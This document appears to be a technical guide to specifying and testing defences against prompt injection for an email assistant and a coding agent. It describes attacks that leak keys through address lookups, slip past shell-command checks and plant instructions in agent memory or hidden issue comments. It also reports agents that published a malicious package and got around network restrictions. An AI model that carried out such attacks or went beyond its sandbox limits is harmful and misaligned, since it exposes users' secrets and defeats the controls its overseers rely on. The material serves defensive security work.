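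Testers need real traffic to measure false alarms. The harmless examples in *PIDS-Bench*, for instance, are mostly a language model's paraphrases of public chatbot instructions, which don't resemble suppliers' emails. The company can run the guard on incoming mail for a few weeks without letting it block anything, and have an employee read every email it flags. The number of legitimate emails flagged, divided by the total number of emails, gives a good estimate of the false-alarm rate, because attacks make up so little of the total. This trial can't measure misses, because nobody knows how many attacks the unflagged mail contains, so the tester also has to send their own attacks.

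### The pass mark and the stopping rule

If the guard breaks a fixed rule even once during a test, it fails. The company then has to find the cause, because repeating the test until the guard passes would not fix the flaw.

To show at 95% confidence that the rate of distorted summaries is at most 2%, the tester needs 149 independent trials without a failure, by the formula for clean tests. A guard with a true rate of 0.5%, four times better than required, has only a 47% chance of passing this test. If the tester instead runs 313 trials and allows up to two failures, the test supports the same 2% bound and this guard passes 79% of the time. The company should choose between such plans before testing, weighing the extra trials against the risk of rejecting a guard that works.

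The stopping rule should end each attack campaign only when the security event occurs or the attacker's budget runs out, even if the attacker seems to be making no progress. In Deep and colleagues' experiment, the guards that eventually failed leaked almost nothing for a long time and then nearly everything in a single round. The input filter broke in round 39, the prompt rules in round 49, the delimiters in round 84, the ranking of instructions in round 247 and the sandwich in round 277. The sandwich's worst score was 0.05 out of 1 after 25 rounds and 0.95 by the end.

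Each round had ten attacks, so the specialist's 100,000 tries on a private copy would take 10,000 rounds. If the company can't run that many, it should lower the number of tries in the clause instead of stopping early and keeping the original promise.

### Signs of a bad test

A buyer can reject many test reports without repeating the experiment. These are the clearest warning signs:

- The report covers only static attacks. PromptArmor, a guard that uses a language model to find and remove injections, let 8% of fixed attacks through in Bhagwatkar and colleagues' test, but their three stages together succeeded in 75.5% of scenarios.
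- It gives only a pooled average. PromptGuard's average attack success rate over five attacks on Qwen3-4B was 10.3%, but the individual rates ranged from 0% to 31.2%. An attacker would choose the last one.
- There is no undefended baseline. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3% of cases without any guard, according to Ma and colleagues, so even a guard that did nothing would have scored almost perfectly.
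- There is no utility figure. On τ-bench, one detector stopped every attack in Bhagwatkar and colleagues' test, but the agent then completed 6.9% of clean tasks instead of 51.7%.

A report can avoid all four problems and still mislead through its choice of scenarios. He et al. selected their 40 tasks because fixed attacks had already succeeded on them against an undefended Qwen3-4B. This makes for a demanding stress test, as they note, but the rates don't estimate how often attacks would succeed in general.

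### What to log in operation

The log already has to record everything the predicates depend on, such as the documents opened and the messages sent. For monitoring, the company should add the following to each decision:

- the versions of the model, guard, system prompt and policy;
- the label of every text in the context, and who or what assigned it;
- the guard's score and verdict, including for mail it let through;
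- each blocked tool call with its parameters;
- for approvals, the exact text the employee saw, the decision and the time it took.

With these records, the company can notice when employees start approving requests within two seconds, or when one sender causes a series of blocked calls. Small leaks deserve attention too, because in Deep and colleagues' campaigns, harmless phrases from the system prompt usually leaked before the secrets did. However, an attacker who practises on a private copy won't leave these traces, so a log without them is weak evidence of safety.

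Missed attacks don't raise alarms, so the company has to look for them. When researchers publish a new kind of attack, the company can search its stored mail for earlier examples and check what the assistant did with them. It can also keep the planted strings in its unreleased documents and search outgoing messages for them every day. The assistant's credentials must not allow it to edit the log. A language model that helps analyse the log will read the attackers' text, so it needs the same protection as the assistant.

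### When to test again

A test result applies to the frozen configuration. The table lists the changes that should trigger a new test and the parts of the test that the company has to repeat.

| Change | What it can invalidate | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model or model version | Every measured rate | Attack campaigns, utility, and a short check that all tool calls still reach the monitor |
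| New system prompt | Rates that depend on the model's caution | Attack campaigns and utility |
| New tool | The assumption that the monitor sees every action | Scripted tests of the tool, alone and in combination with the others |
| New data source | Labels, the adversary statements and the false-alarm rate | Label tests, attacks through the new source, and a trial on its real traffic |
| New guard threshold or policy | Misses, false alarms and utility | All tests of the affected clauses |
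| Stronger attacking model on sale | Bounds that name an older attacker | Attack campaigns |

The agent's model can affect test results as much as the guard does. With the same method and number of rounds, Ma and colleagues' attacks got past PIGuard in 28.0% of cases when the agent used GPT-4o-mini, but in only 4.6% when it used Gemini 2.5 Flash. A company that tested with Gemini 2.5 Flash and later switched to GPT-4o-mini to save money would be relying on a result that no longer applied.

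Some changes happen without a decision by the company. Employees may make vaguer requests as they come to trust the assistant, and a vendor may update a model without changing its name. The company can ask the vendor for a fixed version and run the same small set of test emails and requests every night. Passing these tests is only weak evidence that the guard will stop new attacks, but a sudden change in the results is a reason to repeat the full test before the assistant handles the next morning's mail.

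## A full specification for a coding agent

Each of the email assistant's tools does one kind of thing, so a rule about a tool is also a rule about a kind of event. A coding agent is harder to specify because most of its work goes through a single tool. Suppose the example company also sells a program with private source code and a public list of bug reports (issues), which anyone can add to. A developer asks the agent to fix a bug that a customer reported in an issue. The agent reads the issue, installs the third-party packages the program needs (ready-made code written by strangers), edits files, runs the tests and submits the fix for review.

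### One tool that can do almost anything

The agent needs the shell, the program that executes typed commands, to install packages and run tests. The shell can also delete files, read passwords and contact other computers, so a rule that allows every shell command permits nearly everything. Many products therefore check the text of each command against a list of permitted programs.

*ParseGap* (Li, 2026) ran the checks from eight coding agents and compared each decision with what the command did. All eight approved programs that normally just display information but can write files or start other programs when given certain options. This happened in 9 to 47 of 55 test cases, depending on the product. The check and the shell interpret the text separately, and the program then interprets its own options, so approving the text doesn't guarantee what the command will do. When the complete products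 ran with each of two AI models, forbidden effects got past the user's own restrictions in 14 of the 16 combinations.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes the general problem as a fuzzy security boundary. A browser agent works through clicks and keystrokes, but a rule about clicks would be meaningless. A rule can instead refer to the web requests those clicks cause, which have a clear meaning. For a shell, the corresponding level is the operating system, which controls the files a program can open and the machines it can contact.

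In one reported case, the rule covered individual commands when it should have covered outgoing traffic. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but it allowed a network diagnostic program without asking. An injection in a code file could use that program to leak API keys through address lookups. A limit on all outgoing traffic, including lookups, would have stopped the leak whichever program the attacker chose.

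A sandbox sets such limits by having the operating system restrict what a program can reach. Li ran 83 test commands in the read-only sandbox of OpenAI's Codex CLI, and none made a lasting change to any file. But when a command's text matched one of the user's permission rules, Codex ran it without the sandbox, so a text check turned off the stronger protection.

Li's ShellPlan checks commands more strictly. It interprets a restricted set of commands once and executes exactly that interpretation. None of 90 attack runs succeeded against it, compared with 62 of 90 without a guard. But across ten models, agents completed 74 of 100 ordinary tasks instead of 93, with most of the losses in smaller models. ShellPlan also does not try to protect confidentiality, so the company would still need the sandbox.

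### Useful instructions in untrusted files

The email assistant may take instructions only from its system prompt and from words an employee typed. Under that rule, a coding agent couldn't follow a project's build instructions or do what an issue describes. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that is asked to summarise an issue, finds that it depends on another, and summarises both. The user never mentioned the second issue but would probably welcome its summary. They distinguish this from an injection by where the text came from and how far it changes the task.

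In practice, both are hard to judge from the text. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, comments and proposed code changes for text that GitHub hides from human readers but that agents receive. It confirmed 2,281 passages addressed to AI. Two thirds came from projects coordinating their own agents, and 43 were attacks, of which 19 tried to steal secrets. Anyone who can comment can imitate the projects' hidden notes, because they are plain text, and 47 of those notes recorded approvals or skipped checks.

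A filter has trouble with such material. Of the items that reached manual review, the screening language models had labelled 1,019 as attacks, and the reviewers confirmed 32 of those. Removing hidden comments worked better. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five models, one small model carried out 19% of them, and no model carried out any once the comments were gone. The company should remove hidden text, since doing so has almost no downside, but an attacker can still write the instruction where people can see it. The study didn't count visible injections such as the issue title that reportedly started the Cline incident.

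### What counts as an authorised change

An agent needs different permissions for different requests, unlike a phone app, whose fixed purpose lets its developer list them once. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to comment on an issue, which requires access only to that issue and its comment box. The user then asks for a summary. The permissions should change, but a model that works out the new ones now has the issue's text in its context, including any injection. Clearing the context removes this risk, but the agent also loses everything it has learned.

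*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) proposes CapScope, which sets the agent's permissions before it reads any file. A model predicts the permissions from the user's request and the names of the project's files, and ordinary software then freezes them. Each sub-agent, a helper that handles part of the task, gets only the permissions for its part. In tests on five repair tasks, the injected action ran in 3 of 75 runs with CapScope, compared with 33 to 47 under three other arrangements. CapScope completed 68 of 75 repairs, and the others completed 68 to 72.

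Their opening example also shows the limit of such permissions. A tampered test prints a message that a signing key has changed and that the agent should put the new one into a source file. The attacker knows the new key. No list of forbidden files would include an ordinary source file. CapScope blocks the edit because the sub-agent that runs the tests can't edit source code. But if the message reached the sub-agent that does the editing, the permissions would allow the change.

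Restricting which files the agent may edit cannot block a backdoor while allowing a fix in the same file. The specification below therefore lets the agent edit anything in its own copy of the repository, and a person decides which changes are authorised before they reach the main branch, from which the company builds its releases.

### The specification on one page

All prices, rates and limits in these two tables are illustrative.

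| Clause | Event to prevent | Guarantee | Price of a miss | Price of a false block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets | Data leaves the sandbox for any machine except the code gateway, the test server and the package store | Deterministic rule | $200,000 | $10 |
| Main branch | A change reaches the main branch before an employee who didn't start the task has approved that exact change | Deterministic rule | $100,000 | $50 |
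| Sandbox | A command from the agent runs outside the sandbox without the developer's approval of that exact command | Deterministic rule | $500,000 | $10 |
| Planted change | The proposed fix contains a change that an attacker wanted | At most 2% of attack campaigns, at 95% confidence | $2,000 | $20 |

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Attacker can write | Public issues and comments, and the text and code of third-party packages |
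| Attacker knows | The agent's instructions, the guard's code and the names of the files, but no passwords or keys |
| Attacker can spend | 1,000 tries on a private copy and 20 live issues, revised after each result, using the strongest AI model on sale |
| Model's behaviour | Obeys every instruction it reads, for the three rules; as measured under attack, for planted changes |
| Excluded | Stolen accounts, dishonest staff and flaws in the operating system, which login security, access controls and updates have to cover |
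| Trusted base | The sandbox and its network filter; the software that runs the agent, with its settings; the code gateway, which accepts only new branches; the code server's merge rule; the package store, which holds packages that staff have approved; the model's provider |
| Conditions | Each task starts in a fresh sandbox without memory. The only key inside is the test server's. No automated job runs the agent's code outside the sandbox before review. Release jobs read nothing the agent wrote except merged code |
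| Utility | The agent fixes at least 70 of 100 past bugs and asks each developer for at most five approvals a day |
| Tests | A script attempts every forbidden connection, merge and outside command, and one success fails the guard. For planted changes, 313 campaigns on different tasks, with at most two successes |
| Test again after | A new model, tool, network destination or kind of stored data; a stronger attacking model; a median approval time below five seconds |

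The first three clauses can be rules under the decision procedure because software can observe connections, merges and commands. Software can't recognise a planted change, so the clause on planted changes has a measured bound and relies on the reviewer to catch any that get through. The price in that clause is based on the assumptions that a planted flaw in the product costs $100,000 and that reviewers miss 1 in 50 planted changes.

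The test server's key has to be in the sandbox because the tests use it. Christodorescu and colleagues discuss a similar case, an agent that needs a key to upload software to one server and should use it for nothing else. Tracking the key through the model is impractical because everything the model writes would inherit the labels of everything it has read. The secrets clause therefore restricts where the key can be sent.

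Recent thefts are the reason automated jobs have to wait for review and the merge rule requires a person's approval as well as successful tests. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) describes an attacker who used stolen credentials to push code into tens of thousands of repositories. The attacker sometimes placed a new automated job on a temporary branch, where it could collect secrets without being merged. The malicious code also forged passing test results to satisfy branch protection rules.

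### Three changes and the clauses they break

| Clause | The network list includes a public package registry | The agent keeps memory between sessions | The developer approves commands without reading them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| Main branch | Holds, but lets in package code that nobody has read | Holds | Holds only if the developer's account can't change the merge rule |
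| Sandbox | Holds | Fails if the agent can edit its own settings | Fails |
| Planted change | Needs a new test | Needs a new test | Holds, if reviewers still read the fix |

**A public package registry.** Developers get tired of waiting for staff to approve packages, so the company lets the sandbox contact a public registry. Anyone with an account can upload packages there, so an injection can make the agent upload the source code as a package. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that during an evaluation, an Anthropic agent published a malicious package on the public Python registry that ran on 15 real systems. This wasn't an injection, but it shows that a registry is a way out of a test environment. Blocking uploads still leaves a smaller leak if the registry publishes download counts, because an attacker who owns two packages can learn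 one bit from which of them the agent downloads.

Packages also bring in code. *LivePI* (2026) includes a malicious package that acts as soon as a program loads it, without any injected instructions for a filter to detect. Under the specification this code runs inside the sandbox, but it can read the test server's key and now has somewhere to send it. The main-branch clause helps little, because a reviewer who approves a line naming a new package has probably not read the package.

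The Cline incident shows that an attacker can harm users without changing the main branch. According to Cline, the agent that sorted its issues could run shell commands but could not push code to the repository, and a later audit found no unauthorised changes on the main branch. The attacker reached users through the npm registry instead, so the attack would not have violated a specification with only the main-branch clause. The condition on release jobs rules out the shared cache that exposed the publishing token.

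Cline had tried to revoke the token after the flaw became public, but staff deleted the wrong one, and npm's management page showed no active tokens. Cline now checks that the old credential has stopped working, and its release job no longer uses long-lived npm tokens. The company's tests should include the same check, because a leaked key can't be assumed safe until someone has tried it and found that it no longer works.

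The company can repair the secrets clause by splitting the work between two sandboxes. The first downloads packages from the registry but contains no source code or keys. The second receives the packages, the source code and the test key, and can't reach the registry. The list of packages to download can still leak a little information, so staff should approve new names. Alternatively, the package store can fetch packages for the agent, but it then becomes a target. SC Media reports that OpenAI's agents exploited internal package infrastructure in 2026 to get around network restrictions.

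**Memory between sessions.** The agent starts saving notes about the project so that developers don't have to repeat themselves. The secrets and main-branch clauses still hold, because they already assume that the model obeys every instruction it reads, including those in its notes. The sandbox clause holds only if the notes are separate from the agent's settings. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on Amp, another coding agent, in which an injection made the agent edit its settings file to add commands to the list that ran without approval. Researchers at Cisco used a malicious npm package to alter Claude Code's global memory files and a setting that acts on each user request, and the changes persisted after restarts. Anthropic has since patched this route, according to *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026).

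The evidence on how easily outside text gets into memory is mixed. In informal attempts, Gadgil and colleagues had little success getting Claude Code and Codex to overwrite their own memory files. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) reports an attack designed for this purpose, with average injection success rates of 66.9% on Claude Code and 73.7% on OpenClaw. A specification should use the results from the dedicated attack.

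Once an instruction is in memory, a model's refusal doesn't remove it. Gadgil and colleagues planted an instruction in an agent's memory to add code that exposes a private key, then gave the agent ordinary programming tasks in successive sessions. They repeated this ten times per model. Claude Opus 4.7 never added the code, but it left the instruction in place every time. Claude Haiku 4.5 added the code in 60% of first sessions and in all later ones, apparently because it found the code in a file it had written earlier. A developer who switches to a cheaper model could therefore trigger an attack that the better model had refused.

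The 2% bound for planted changes no longer applies, because the company tested only single tasks with an empty memory. A new test campaign has to run over several sessions and count a planted change in any session. The company can limit the damage by labelling notes as untrusted, keeping them out of the settings and deleting them after, say, 30 days. A warning in the prompt is weaker. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, such a warning substantially reduced the number of malicious notes but gave limited protection against those already stored.

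**Approval without reading.** The sandbox clause allows commands to run outside the sandbox if the developer has approved them, so it depends on the developer reading them. Anthropic found that people mostly don't. These commands run with the developer's access, which includes passwords, release keys and the right to push code, so an injected command can also break the secrets clause. Another employee has to approve each change to the main branch, which protects it unless the developer's account can switch that rule off. If the reviewer also stops reading and misses half of the planted flaws instead of 1 in 50, the expected cost of a planted change rises from $2,000 to $50,000.

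Cursor, an AI code editor, had a similar weakness. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a case in which a malicious ticket in the issue tracker Jira made Cursor leak secrets from the repository and cloud credentials from the developer's computer. The attack worked only if the developer had switched off approval for Jira or let the agent run commands automatically, but a developer who approves every request is hardly better protected.

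The simplest fix is to remove the exception, so that the agent never runs anything outside the sandbox and developers type such commands themselves. If this happens three times a working day at $10 each, it costs about $7,500 a year. If a miss costs $500,000, removing the exception pays for itself when an attack would otherwise have at least a 1.5% chance of succeeding each year. Nakibly and Babo found one hidden attack per 3.3 million items. At that rate, a project with 200 new issues and comments a day would receive one about every 45 years, or a 2.2% chance each year. Some of those attacks would fail anyway, so the decision is close for an obscure project.

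It isn't close for a prominent one. Of the 43 attacks, 19 targeted repositories belonging to six large technology companies, and nine named the agent's actual tools or output fields, which suggests that the attackers had studied the project first. The average rate is a poor measure of the risk from such attackers, so a company that expects them should remove the exception. Doing so takes continuing work because, as Anthropic points out, someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability. If nobody does, developers will probably start running the agent without the sandbox.
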